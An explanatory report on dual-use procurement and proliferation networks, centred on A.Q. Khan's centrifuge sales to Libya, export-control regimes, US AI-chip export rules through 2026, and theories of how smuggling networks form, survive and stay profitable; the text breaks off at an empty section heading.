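# Non-state procurement and proliferation networks for dual-use technology

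## What a procurement network is and what it trades in

A procurement network is a group of people and firms that obtain controlled technology for a buyer who could not get it openly. A proliferation network sells or passes such technology on to new holders, and the same people can do both. On 4 October 2003, Italian authorities in the port of Taranto searched a German-owned ship, the BBC China, and confiscated five containers bound for Libya. The containers held thousands of machined aluminium parts for gas centrifuges, which spin at high speed to enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. A small engineering firm in Malaysia had made the parts, and a businessman in Dubai had sent them on. According to Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), the firm's managers thought the order was for ordinary oil and gas work.

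### Dual-use goods and the people who move them

The managers' belief was plausible because the parts were dual-use. Dual-use goods, software or knowledge have both civilian and military uses. When the Malaysian police showed photographs of the seized parts to experts at the country's Atomic Energy Licensing Board, the experts could not say for certain that they came from a centrifuge. Without seeing more of the assembly, they thought the pieces might fit many industrial or household machines. The factory had bought its raw material, 300 metric tons of aluminium bars and tubes, from a German company's subsidiary in Singapore, and the police noted that these were not controlled items. Such a part becomes a weapons component because of the other parts it is used with and the buyer at the end of the chain, and a network's members work to hide both.

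The broker matches buyers with suppliers and arranges the deal. In the Libyan case, the broker was B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who got to know the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan while selling air conditioners to Khan's laboratory. Brokers rarely know how to make anything, so they need an engineer to judge which machines and materials are suitable. Tahir placed one, Urs Tinner, in the Malaysian factory as a consultant. Tinner took back the drawings whenever a component was finished and told the staff this was to protect trade secrets.

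A financier puts up the money, or moves it so that the payment does not lead back to the buyer. Some deals involve no financier. Tahir told the police that an Iranian customer paid about $3 million in cash for two containers of used centrifuges, and that the money arrived in two briefcases at a Dubai apartment. A freight forwarder books the transport and prepares the shipping papers, usually for many clients at once and often without knowing what is in the boxes.

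A front company hides the real buyer. The Malaysian factory sent its four consignments to a trading company in Dubai, and the police found no document showing that the factory had shipped anything to Libya. Transshipment is sending goods through a third country, as happened here, and diversion is redirecting them from their declared user to someone else.

How much each participant knew is usually the hardest thing to establish. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police concluded that some European suppliers probably understood what the components were for, but that other suppliers and the Malaysian firm's management did not. The finding about the firm's management deserves a little caution, since it cleared a Malaysian company in a case that was embarrassing Malaysia.

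### Who directs the supply, and who buys

Who directs a network and who buys from it are separate questions, though people often call a network "state-sponsored" because a state ended up with the goods. State direction, in the strict sense, means that a government starts the activity, pays for it and can stop it. Tolerating a network or buying from it is not enough. Libya was a customer for centrifuges, which makes a state the end user but does not show that any state ran the business. Treating the two questions separately gives four types of network.

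| Type | Who directs the supply | Who uses the goods |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement run by officials | A government, through its own agencies and staff | The same government |
| Private suppliers serving a state buyer | The suppliers, who fill a government's orders for profit and can refuse them | That government |
| Self-directed network | Its own members, who go looking for customers | Whoever pays, which may be a state |
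| Non-state end user | The group itself, or suppliers it finds | An armed group, a sect or a private company |

Real networks move between these types. After India's nuclear test of May 1974, Pakistan built an enrichment plant at Kahuta, and Khan had to buy equipment for it discreetly, mostly in Europe. He was buying for a government programme, but many of his European suppliers were private and worked for profit. According to Tahir, he and Khan were shipping used centrifuges to Iran by the mid-1990s, and in 1997 they met Libyan representatives in Istanbul. Largely the same contacts were now supplying new customers. How much Pakistan's government knew of these sales is still disputed, and even if it knew of them, it did not necessarily direct them. Tahir described the group as loose, with no rigid hierarchy and no head, though he had reason to play down any chain of command.

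The last row of the table does not fit AI well. In writing on weapons proliferation, "non-state buyers" usually means terrorists. A Chinese technology company that ends up with smuggled chips is also literally a non-state end user, but it has revenue, engineers and a lawful business, and it may or may not be buying with a government's needs in mind.

### How export controls work

Governments control exports by listing the goods, software and technology they restrict, usually defined by technical thresholds. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security maintains this list, called the Commerce Control List. An exporter may need a licence for a listed item, depending on the destination. Officials decide on licence applications under a stated policy. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the applicant can show a strong reason for an exception,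 while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open.

Export licensing officials need to know where the goods will end up. The usual evidence is an end-user statement, in which the buyer declares who will use the goods and for what, and promises not to pass them on without consent. A front company can easily sign a false one, so governments also send officials to check the goods after delivery, if the host country lets them in. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the bureau puts a company on an Unverified List if the host government's delays prevent a check for 60 days. After a further 60-day process, the bureau can move the company to the Entity List, a trade blacklist whose members cannot receive specified US goods without a licence.

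Control lists don't cover everything a weapons programme can use, as the Malaysian aluminium shows. "Catch-all" rules therefore require a licence even for unlisted goods when the exporter knows, or the government has warned, that they are meant for a forbidden use such as a nuclear weapons programme. These rules work only if someone in the supply chain knows the purpose, and Tinner had taken care to keep it from the factory staff. Malaysia did not pass a comprehensive export control law until 2010.

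A country's refusal to export a lathe achieves little if another country sells the same one. Supplier states have therefore formed groups that agree on common lists and guidelines: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group for chemical and biological materials, the Missile Technology Control Regime, and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and general dual-use goods. Members carry out the guidelines through their own laws. None of these groups is a treaty, and countries outside a group have no obligation to follow its guidelines.

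UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, binds every member state. It forbids governments from helping non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires them to pass laws against such activity and to control exports, transit and transshipment. It defines a non-state actor as a person or body not acting under the lawful authority of any state. A private network acting without that authority is therefore a non-state actor even if it sells to a government.

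The resolution concerns weapons of mass destruction and the means of delivering them, so it gives little basis for controlling AI chips as such. The United States imposed its chip controls under a domestic statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, after consulting allies. Like older export controls, they do little to establish where goods end up. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that chip controls assume that someone can verify the end user after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but do not themselves provide the means to do either.

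### US controls on AI chips since 2022

The thresholds have moved several times, mostly around products of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips.

- 7 October 2022: The Bureau of Industry and Security added certain advanced chips, and computers containing them, to the control list. It also required licences for goods going into Chinese supercomputers and advanced chip factories, and extended US rules to some items made abroad.
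- 17 October 2023: In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the bureau announced a tighter version. As Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) explains, the changes of that year were meant to close technical gaps, prevent legal workarounds and combat smuggling. Nvidia sold China a weaker chip, the H20, which it had designed to comply with US limits.
- April 2025: The US government told Nvidia on 9 April that the H20 now needed a licence too, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. In July the Commerce Department reversed course and said that it would grant the licences. Chinese authorities then told domestic companies not to buy the chip.
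- 8 December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), published the day before, rated the H200 at almost six times the power of the H20.

The bureau put the H200 decision into law on 15 January 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for license applications covering the H200 and comparable or weaker chips. Shipments to China may not exceed half the number of chips sold for use in the United States, an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export, and the buyer must screen its own customers.

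The US licensed far more AI chips for China than were delivered. A Romanian news article of November 2026, *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială*, cites congressional data showing that the administration licensed almost 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Yet The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* reported that in July the official in charge of export controls told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone. Beijing was also restricting imports. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* put the number of H200s waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland at around 600,000.

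Sales did pick up, and in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. On 17 November, the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and gave no reason (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales but was not chief executive when Kress spoke, has since returned to the job, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). The licensing route formally remains open, but Nvidia's halt is the most recent news on shipments. A separate rule of 19 November covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres.

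The legal status of a chip model can change within a few months, and so can demand for smuggled units. A count of diverted chips therefore means little without the date and the model.

### Chips, weights and know-how

Of the things that somebody building advanced AI might want to acquire, chips are the most like centrifuge parts. Only a few companies can make them, and they have to be shipped across borders with paperwork. Ansari says regulators concentrate on computing power rather than on data, algorithms or trained models because large installations draw enough electricity to be noticeable, sellers can refuse to supply them, and their output can be measured. Diverting chips gives the buyer only those chips, not the ability to make more. Brokers, forwarders and front companies do the same jobs in the chip trade as they did in Dubai.

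Model weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up an AI model. They are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and customs officers don't see the transfer. The closest parallel in the Libyan case is the set of drawings that Tinner kept collecting from the factory floor. But someone who buys drawings still needs the metal, machines and skill to make what they show, whereas a weights file is the finished product. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, is a partial substitute for stealing the weights.

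Training know-how is the ability to produce such a model. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and from colleagues, and which documents do not fully convey. It spreads when people change jobs, advise a new employer or teach. Khan's customers also needed know-how. The Malaysian police recorded an allegation that a British middleman had twice arranged for seven or eight Libyan technicians to attend courses in Spain on operating a lathe. Governments try to control know-how. The October 2022 rules, for instance, restrict the help that Americans may give to certain Chinese chip factories without a licence. However, limits on what someone explains to a colleague are hard to enforce.

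The goods also depend on one another. A buyer has little use for stolen model weights without chips to run them on, and even a buyer with a warehouse of chips cannot train a leading model without people who know how.

### The cases that came to light

Almost everything on the public record about procurement networks comes from operations that failed. The Malaysian investigation began because American and British intelligence officers brought information to the police in November 2003; the factory's staff had noticed nothing suspicious. Even the seizure of cargo from the BBC China may have been incomplete. Tahir claimed that the ship was also carrying aluminium castings and a dynamo for a Libyan workshop, which nobody stopped, and that electrical equipment reached Libya through Dubai two weeks later. Tahir was an interested witness, and the police were using his story to cast doubt on how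 others had handled the ship. If his account is true, deliveries continued during the weeks when Western governments were watching most closely.

Suppose there are 100 careless networks and 100 careful ones, and that investigators catch 40% of the careless and 5% of the careful. The public record will then hold 45 cases, 40 of them involving careless networks. A reader of those files would conclude that most networks are careless, when only half are. Investigators also have more chances to find a large or long-lived network, so the known cases may overstate how big these operations usually are. There is no simple way to correct for these biases, because nobody knows the real detection rates.

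A lack of reported diversion is just as hard to interpret. For years Huang maintained that there was no evidence of Nvidia chips being diverted to China, according to Engadget's *Jensen Huang admits NVIDIA AI chips were shipped to China*. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing*. His earlier statements had given outsiders very little information about how many chips were being diverted.

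Covert test purchases and trade statistics avoid part of this difficulty because, unlike court files and police reports, they do not start from an arrest. The number of court files and police reports depends on how many people are looking for smuggling. The United States is now sending export-control officers to its embassies to police chip smuggling, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. That will probably produce more cases even if smuggling does not increase.

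## Theories of how supply networks form and break

When police arrest a broker or customs officers seize a container, the trade may stop, pause or continue through other people. The outcome depends on how the remaining members are connected and whether anyone can do the arrested person's job. After the 2003 seizure of centrifuge parts bound for Libya, several political scientists studied this problem, mostly using nuclear and missile cases, and reached different conclusions.

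### Proliferation rings

Export controls are based on the assumption that a few advanced countries make the difficult equipment and can refuse to sell it. In *Proliferation Rings*, Braun and Chyba (2004) argued that this was ceasing to be true. They call the members of the formal nuclear exporters' groups, and companies based in those countries, "first-tier" suppliers. All other suppliers are "second-tier", such as Pakistan for centrifuges and North Korea for missiles. They use "proliferation ring" to mean a set of developing countries that fill the gaps in their weapons programmes by trading with each other, either directly between governments or through private suppliers.

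Their main example was a barter between Pakistan and North Korea. Pakistan wanted a missile that could reach deep into India but was short of hard currency. North Korea had such a missile, the Nodong, and wanted a new route to bomb material because a 1994 agreement with the United States had frozen its plutonium production. Pakistan tested its version of the Nodong in April 1998, and Khan's laboratory reportedly began sending North Korea centrifuge drawings and components that year.

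Braun and Chyba expected such trade to grow as more countries learned to manufacture for themselves. They thought export controls would eventually become irrelevant, weapons programmes would get cheaper and quicker, and other governments would have less time to react. They still wanted stronger controls, but expected reducing countries' demand for weapons to matter more and more.

Braun and Chyba had little evidence about the speed of nuclear programmes. Pakistan started its programme in 1972 and seems to have produced highly enriched uranium only in 1985 or 1986. They inferred from a CIA estimate that North Korea might need half as long, but this was a forecast, and they acknowledged that the programme's starting date was hard to establish. Montgomery points out in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, used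 plutonium, so Khan's centrifuges did not bring it forward.

### Stars with a hub

Alexander Montgomery's *Ringing in Proliferation* (2005) answered Braun and Chyba a year after their article. It argued that Iran, Libya and North Korea had not significantly shortened their development times, because they lacked the tacit knowledge to use what they bought. A customer that cannot get its centrifuges to work cannot supply them to others, so everyone depends on the few suppliers with working programmes. The network is therefore star-shaped, with customers around a hub.

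Montgomery's hubs are states, mainly Pakistan. Removing one means persuading a government to stop, and Montgomery thought that offers of diplomatic and economic benefits worked best alongside credible threats and clear red lines. Regime change, which some in Washington favoured at the time, was unnecessary if a few hubs held the network together.

The two sides disagree about whether customers will learn enough to become suppliers. If they do, they start trading with one another, and the star gradually gains links between its outer points. The two sides disagree less about the network's shape than their vocabulary suggests. By "ring", Braun and Chyba meant a trading circle, not a closed loop. They compared North Korea's missile sales to the hub and spokes of a wheel, and described the centrifuge trade as centred on Pakistan.

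The structure of supply networks may differ from one technology to another. Kinsella and Montgomery, in *Arms Supply and Proliferation Networks*, describe the missile trade as denser and more reciprocal than the nuclear trade, which still runs through hubs. They attribute the nuclear pattern to the difficulty of passing on tacit knowledge.

### A network of nine

A network's shape affects how well it survives the loss of a member. In a star network of nine members, eight deal only with the hub. If the hub is removed, none of the 28 possible pairs of survivors (8 × 7 ÷ 2) is connected. If the nine instead form a loop, each dealing with two neighbours, removing any one member leaves a chain of eight. All 28 pairs can still reach each other, though goods may have to pass through more hands.

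Boureston and Russell explain in *Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks and Nuclear Proliferation* that Montgomery also considered a third shape, the clique, in which everybody deals with everybody else.

| Nine members | Star | Closed loop | Clique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working relationships | 8 | 9 | 36 |
| Pairs still connected after the worst single loss (of 28) | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| Average after losing one member at random (of 28) | 24.9 | 28 | 28 |
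| Pairs still connected after the worst two losses (of 21) | 0 | 9 | 21 |
| Others whom one arrested member can name | 1, or 8 if it is the hub | 2 | 8 |

In a star network of nine people, where everyone trades through a central hub, a random arrest does little harm eight times out of nine, because it removes an ordinary member and the rest keep trading. But any ordinary member can tell the police who the hub is. In a clique, where everyone is connected to everyone else, a single informant can name all the members, but the police have to catch nearly all of them to end the trade. Montgomery likewise argued in 2005 that the connections in dense networks are easier to discover, but that there are more of them to cut.

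The table counts connections but does not show what travels along them. Suppose only one member of the loop can make centrifuge rotors. Without that member, all 28 pairs stay connected, but nobody has rotors to sell. In a star, removing the hub disconnects the other members, but customers may still get supplies from sources investigators have not noticed. A diagram of who knows whom is therefore a poor guide to what a network can still deliver, unless it also shows who can make or obtain what.

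Profit gives brokers a reason to build star-shaped networks with themselves at the centre, even where tacit knowledge matters little. A broker earns a margin only while buyers and suppliers cannot find each other, so Kinsella and Montgomery suggest that brokers should try to keep rivals from connecting them. They also cite an argument by the criminologist Carlo Morselli and colleagues that people motivated by money expect to be paid fairly soon, while a political group can stay hidden and wait. If so, people in commercial networks should be more willing to risk exposure for faster deals, and investigators should find the centres of these networks more easily.

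### If somebody can replace the hub

The network can survive losing its hub if one of the eight ordinary members is a deputy who already deals with the other seven. When the hub is removed, the deputy becomes the centre of a smaller star, and all 28 pairs of ordinary members stay connected. This requires seven extra relationships, each of which gives the police another way to find the deputy.

When a hub has no deputy, a newcomer has to rebuild the contacts. If hubs last an average of L months before the authorities remove them, and a replacement takes R months, the network works L/(L + R) of the time. With L at 24 months, the network works 89% of the time if replacement takes three months, 50% if it takes two years, and 17% if it takes ten years.

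How long it takes to replace a hub depends on what the hub contributed. Khan had centrifuge designs, a national laboratory, and supplier contacts that went back to his years in the Netherlands. Few people could have assembled all that. A chip broker needs customers, a willing distributor, a few companies and a freight forwarder, which many electronics traders could arrange. Removing a hub should therefore do lasting damage to a centrifuge network but much less to a chip network. The exception would be a hub with unusual access, such as someone inside a server manufacturer who can obtain large allocations of chips.

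Investigators can also gain more from watching a hub than from arresting the person who runs it. According to Montgomery's later essay, American and British intelligence agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya, and had infiltrated the network extensively before they closed it. Because the customers used the same parts from the same source, discovering the supplier exposed their programmes too. Montgomery goes as far as calling the net effect of the centrifuge sales a success for nonproliferation, because of this exposure and because poor designs held the buyers back. Governments that delay closing a hub risk its customers learning more in the meantime than investigators do.

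### Where brokers set up

In 2012 the political scientist Justin Hastings studied how goods travelled through the same network. A coordinator who moves goods for a government can use diplomats with legal immunity, diplomatic bags and state transport aircraft. This coordinator has little need to settle in a particular foreign port and can spread operations over many countries. A coordinator without state help depends on commercial shipping, foreign company law and local acquaintances. Only a few places offer all of these on favourable terms, so the business clusters there.

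Hastings compared two periods of Khan's career. While Pakistan was building its own enrichment programme, its agents could often ship goods there directly from the country of purchase. The later shipments to Libya took much less direct routes, through transport hubs that the network neither built nor controlled. These hubs are chokepoints, and Hastings wanted the countries that host them to join nonproliferation efforts that had concentrated on supplier countries.

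In a reply, *Technology, not Geography, Drives Current Nuclear Trafficking Decision Making*, Stephanie Lieggi of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies accepted the history but doubted that it would predict later cases. Diplomatic bags are of little use for large equipment, and ordinary freight is often quicker than anything a government can provide. After Khan's network collapsed, other brokers supplying Pakistan's programme still chose commercial operators and ports such as Dubai. North Korean shipments to Myanmar followed the same pattern. Lieggi argued that the technology a buyer wants explains the route better than the broker's access to a state does.

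Lieggi's objection is strong, because the goods changed between Hastings's two periods along with the state support. The network went from collecting items for Pakistan to supplying Libya with something close to a complete enrichment plant. A better test would compare brokers with and without government help who moved the same goods in the same years. Researchers may not yet know enough to run one. Hastings, Stulberg and Baxter wrote in *Technology, Materials, and Knowledge Transfer in Nuclear Proliferation Networks* (2025) that the field still lacked a systematic understanding of how different networks are organised.

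For chips, both theories predict smuggling in much the same places. Smugglers without state help should gather where the electronics trade is busiest, and so should anyone who wants fast freight. Finding smugglers in Singapore or Malaysia would therefore not support one theory over the other.

### How many losses a smuggler can bear

Smugglers can lose part of their goods and still make money. Suppose a smuggler buys chips for a total cost C and sells those that arrive at a markup m, so that a full delivery would bring in C(1 + m). If a share q of the goods is lost on the way, revenue falls to C(1 + m)(1 − q). Setting this equal to C gives the break-even loss rate:

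q = m/(1 + m)

In 2025 an industry executive estimated that banned Nvidia chips sold through intermediaries carried a markup of 30–50%, according to Beven's Economist article *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*. A smuggler charging a 30% markup breaks even when 23% of the goods are lost, and one charging 50% breaks even when a third are lost. The estimate comes from one person and predates the American decisions to license H20 and H200 sales to China, so it is a poor guide to margins in late 2026.

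The formula counts only the cost of the chips. Kinsella and Montgomery explain that illegal trade is expensive because reliable information about goods and prices is scarce and nobody can sue a partner who cheats. If such costs add 10% to the purchase price, the break-even loss rate falls from 23% to 15% at the lower markup, and from 33% to 27% at the higher one.

Punishment changes the result much more. Let f be the expected penalty for each lost shipment, as a multiple of what the shipment cost. It combines the size of the penalty with the chance of receiving it: if courts impose a fine of ten times the cost after one loss in ten, f is 1. The break-even rate becomes:

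q = m/(1 + m + f)

| Expected penalty (f) | 30% markup | 50% markup | 100% markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 33% | 50% |
| 1 × cost | 13% | 20% | 33% |
| 5 × cost | 5% | 8% | 14% |
| 10 × cost | 3% | 4% | 8% |

Investigators may also catch a smuggler long after the chips have arrived. A 3% chance of a penalty worth ten times the purchase cost has an expected cost of 30% of the purchase cost, which cancels a 30% markup even if every shipment gets through. On these figures, a modest risk of serious punishment deters more than frequent seizures do. But prison terms are hard to convert into money, and the expected penalty is close to zero for an organiser beyond prosecutors' reach. The people facing the greatest legal risk may be hired hands who earn only a small part of the margin.

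Smugglers can raise their markup as they lose more goods. If losses rise to half of all goods and there are no penalties, they need a markup of 100% to break even, and a buyer with no good substitute may pay it. Stricter enforcement can therefore raise prices without ending the trade, although fewer people will buy.

A dealer's markup also implies an upper limit on the share of goods the dealer expects to lose. Dealers who stay in business at a 30% markup presumably expect to lose less than 23% of their goods. This limit is unreliable because a buyer who pays in advance bears the loss instead of the dealer, and several intermediaries may be sharing the markup.

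Centrifuges had hardly any market price. Braun and Chyba cite an estimate that the Libyan purchases brought Khan's network about $100 million. A seller without competitors can charge whatever the customer will pay, so occasional seizures were unlikely to make the business unprofitable. Suppliers also cooperated because they were paid high prices. Boureston and Russell report that Pakistan, when it was the buyer, overpaid companies to overlook licence requirements.

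### Why states hire private agents and lose control of them

A government that buys through private brokers depends on agents whose interests differ from its own and whose conduct it cannot fully observe, which economists call a principal–agent problem. Hastings (2019), in *Hybrid Networks and the Future of Proliferation*, argued that governments seeking nuclear weapons can no longer build them with their own resources alone, and need private people and firms around the world to find, move and sell technology.

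A private trading company can approach a manufacturer that would turn an embassy away, and the government can deny all knowledge if the deal goes wrong. Pakistan ran purchasing missions from its embassies, but also used front companies, intermediaries and members of the Pakistani diaspora to obtain goods that officials could not easily ask for.

The broker, however, learns things the government does not know, such as which suppliers are willing to sell and what they really charge. A dishonest broker can overcharge the government or deliver inferior parts. The broker can also sell the same goods to someone else, since he keeps his contacts after the order is complete.

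A broker could make a profit G from an unauthorised sale. The government would discover the sale with probability d, and the broker would then lose L through lost orders and punishment. The sale is worthwhile if G is greater than d × L. If d is 10% and L is $20 million, any side deal with a profit above $2 million is worthwhile. When the government completes its own programme, it orders less, so L falls and smaller deals become worthwhile.

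The timing in Pakistan fits this reasoning, though it proves little. Pakistan was producing highly enriched uranium by the mid-1980s, and Khan's laboratory had moved to a better centrifuge by 1995. The sale to Iran that Tahir described came in 1994 and 1995. Christopher Clary's thesis, as summarised by the Federation of American Scientists, traces Khan's enterprise to part of Pakistan's state procurement network of the 1970s and 1980s. Clary called the outcome the worst loss of control over nuclear technology ever.

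An agent can act for a principal in some transactions and on his own account in others, and Pakistan's control over Khan probably varied from deal to deal. Braun and Chyba would be surprised if Khan had arranged the exchange with North Korea without higher approval, since Pakistan's armed forces gained a missile from it. They found it much harder to see how helping Iran served Pakistan's interests. They also noted objections to both extreme accounts, in which Khan acted either purely for the government or entirely on his own.

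Governments can tighten control over their agents, but doing so makes their own involvement easier to expose. Close supervision creates records and witnesses, which weakens the deniability that made a private agent attractive. Employing several competing agents reduces dependence on any one of them but lets more people into the secret. A government can also buy a stake in a supplier. In 1987 an Iraqi state front company secretly bought half of H+H Metalform, a German machine-tool firm that went on to supply Iraq's rocket programme. That gave Iraq influence over the firm but also created a shareholding for investigators to find.

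### Predictions to test

The theories lead to expectations that inspection files, court records, prices and trade data could contradict:

- If Braun and Chyba are right, former customers start selling what they have learned to make, and later programmes take less time than earlier ones. Customers who remain dependent on the original supplier for decades would count against them.
- If Montgomery is right, deliveries to most customers stop for years after a hub closes. Where the hub is only a well-connected trader, as in much of the chip business, new sellers should appear within months.
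- Hastings's theory requires brokers with state help to use more scattered locations than brokers without it, even when both move similar goods. If both groups use the same commercial ports, Lieggi has the better explanation.
- When losses or penalties rise, the smuggling markup should rise or the volume should fall. If neither changes after a wave of seizures, the authorities are probably catching only a small part of the trade.
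- Agents should begin selling to outsiders when their government's orders decline, and more often where officials supervise them loosely. Unauthorised sales at the height of a well-supervised programme would be hard to reconcile with the principal–agent account.

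## Inspection and police records: the Khan nuclear network

Most of what is known about A.Q. Khan's network comes from two investigations. Malaysian police questioned the broker, B.S.A. Tahir, and examined the records of the factory that made the parts Italian authorities seized in 2003. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, spent nearly five years working out what Libya had bought. The findings are detailed on Libya and Malaysia, less detailed on Iran and North Korea, and least detailed on Pakistan, where the technology came from.

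### How a gas centrifuge works

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, with only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3–5% uranium-235, and a bomb needs around 90%. To raise the share, engineers turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride (UF6), and feed it into a thin-walled cylinder called a rotor, which spins extremely fast inside a casing. The heavier molecules move towards the wall, leaving slightly more uranium-235 near the middle. One centrifuge changes the mixture very little, so a plant connects many of them in a cascade, where each stage passes its gas to the next.

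Khan's network sold two Pakistani centrifuge models. Albright and Hinderstein explained in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005) that the P-1 has an aluminium rotor. The P-2 has a rotor made of maraging steel, a stronger alloy, so it spins faster and enriches more uranium. IAEA inspectors call the Libyan versions L-1 and L-2.

### What the investigators could find out

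The Malaysian police had access to the factory's staff, its delivery notes and Tahir, so they could establish what the factory made and where in Dubai it sent the goods. For events outside Malaysia they depended largely on Tahir, who was often repeating what Khan had told him. They also made mistakes in their haste, publishing their findings about three months after British and American officers first approached them. The Inspector General of Police gives the number of component types as 14 in one place and 12 in another, and describes UF6 as "enriched uranium", although UF6 is the gas fed into a centrifuge, whether or not it is enriched.

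The inspectors had far better access. The IAEA's final report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), draws on site visits, dust samples, payment and shipping records, and interviews with Libyan scientists and members of the network. But Libya had little paperwork left from the 1980s and early 1990s, and Pakistan would not let the inspectors question Khan in person. According to Albright and Hinderstein, the inspectors could only send him written questions. Their task was to check Libya's declarations, not to establish who in Pakistan had approved the sales.

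The IAEA calls a Libyan statement "consistent" with its findings when the statement fits everything the inspectors know. It uses "not inconsistent", a lower grade of confidence, when the inspectors have too little information to confirm a statement but nothing credible against it. The agency judged Libya's account of its large L-2 order "consistent" and its account of a 1991 deal "not inconsistent".

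Although Libya was cooperating, the timeline it handed over in December 2003 was incomplete. It dated Libya's centrifuge purchases from 1995. In early 2007 members of the network told the inspectors about older contacts, and Libya then supplied the details. Crail notes in *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* that the omissions did not point to any attempt to keep a weapons capability. Tahir had dated Libya's approach to Khan even later, to 1997. He either did not know about the earlier dealings or kept quiet about them.

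### Libya's purchases, 1984–2003

In January 1984, a senior Libyan official met Khan. Libya was already trying to build centrifuges with the help of a foreign expert. Khan described what an enrichment programme would require and offered to sell the technology. The Libyans decided that they did not have the people or the industry for it and declined.

Contact resumed after five years, and following meetings in late 1989 and January 1991, Libya agreed to buy L-1 technology. It received some drawings and components, but no complete machines. Libyan officials told the IAEA that the information was not worth what they had paid. They also blamed the 1992 UN embargo for stopping the rest of the deal, and both explanations may be true. Much of the undelivered equipment stayed in storage in Dubai, where Iranian scientists later saw it and received some of it.

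Libya renewed contact in 1995, and in 1997 it received 20 assembled L-1 centrifuges and components for another 200. It did not complete a successful test of one machine until October 2000. Libyan engineers then began installing three cascades, of 9, 19 and 64 machines. They had finished none of them by April 2002, when the government moved the equipment for security reasons.

Even if completed, these cascades would have been tiny. Albright and Hinderstein estimated that 500 P-1 machines could produce about a quarter of a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium in a year. At that rate, 92 machines would need more than 20 years to make enough for one bomb.

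Libya's next order was much larger. After receiving two L-2 centrifuges in September 2000, it ordered 5,000, later raising the number to 10,000, along with piping, vacuum equipment and everything else a plant needs. Each centrifuge had roughly 100 components, so the order required about a million parts. Albright and Hinderstein calculated that the plant could have supplied about ten weapons a year, and thought the network might have finished assembling it in four or five years. At this point, Libya itself had done little more than test the older model.

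L-2 components began arriving in quantity in December 2002. By the IAEA's count, the equipment came from entities in 13 countries, but it included no rotating parts, so Libya could not assemble a single centrifuge from it. Rotors were the hardest part to make, and a South African company, Tradefin Engineering, had tried and failed to produce the steel ones. There may be a small exception to the absence of rotors, because the Institute for Science and International Security's *Libya* (2010) lists a separate analysis of P-2 rotor assemblies that the network delivered to Libya. These could be the rotors of the two sample machines.

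The network also supplied around two tonnes of UF6 in 2000 and 2001, after talks about supplying 20 tonnes. Tahir told the police that Khan had spoken of sending UF6 by air from Pakistan. The inspectors traced the cylinders' route but could not confirm where the gas came from, because its impurities matched nothing in their databases.

### Who did what

The police account of who did what relies mostly on Tahir's statements, though documents support the parts involving Malaysia. Tahir ran a family computer business in Dubai and contributed mainly as an organiser. In 2001 he planned to have components made in Turkey, then changed his mind and took the order to the Malaysian factory, Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE).

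Peter Griffin, a British businessman, allegedly planned Machine Shop 1001, a workshop in Libya that was to make centrifuge parts the network could not buy elsewhere. He also allegedly supplied it with a lathe and an Italian furnace. In SCOPE's files, the police found a short feasibility note, dated March 2001 and apparently signed by Griffin, that recommended machine tools for the factory. Urs Tinner later installed one of the recommended models there. According to Tahir, Tinner took the consultant's job because Griffin had proved unsuitable.

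Tinner's family supported him from Switzerland. His father Friedrich, a mechanical engineer who had dealt with Khan since the 1980s, helped buy the factory's machines, and his brother Marco's company imported some of them. Friedrich allegedly also prepared centrifuge components, including safety valves, and had European firms make others. He kept no stock and arranged for the goods to be sent to Dubai.

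Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer living in Switzerland, had worked for the vacuum-technology company Leybold Heraeus. Tahir said that Lerch tried and failed to get pipes for the Libyan workshop from South Africa, although Libya had already paid. If so, the customer carried the risk of non-delivery, as it had in 1991.

In South Africa, Tradefin built the equipment for feeding gas into the centrifuges and drawing it out. Turkish workshops assembled motors, power supplies and ring magnets from imported parts. Albright and Hinderstein counted about half a dozen key workshops, each of which the network had picked for a particular type of component. As a result, no workshop held more than a fraction of the design, but investigators had more places to look.

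### The factory and the seized parts

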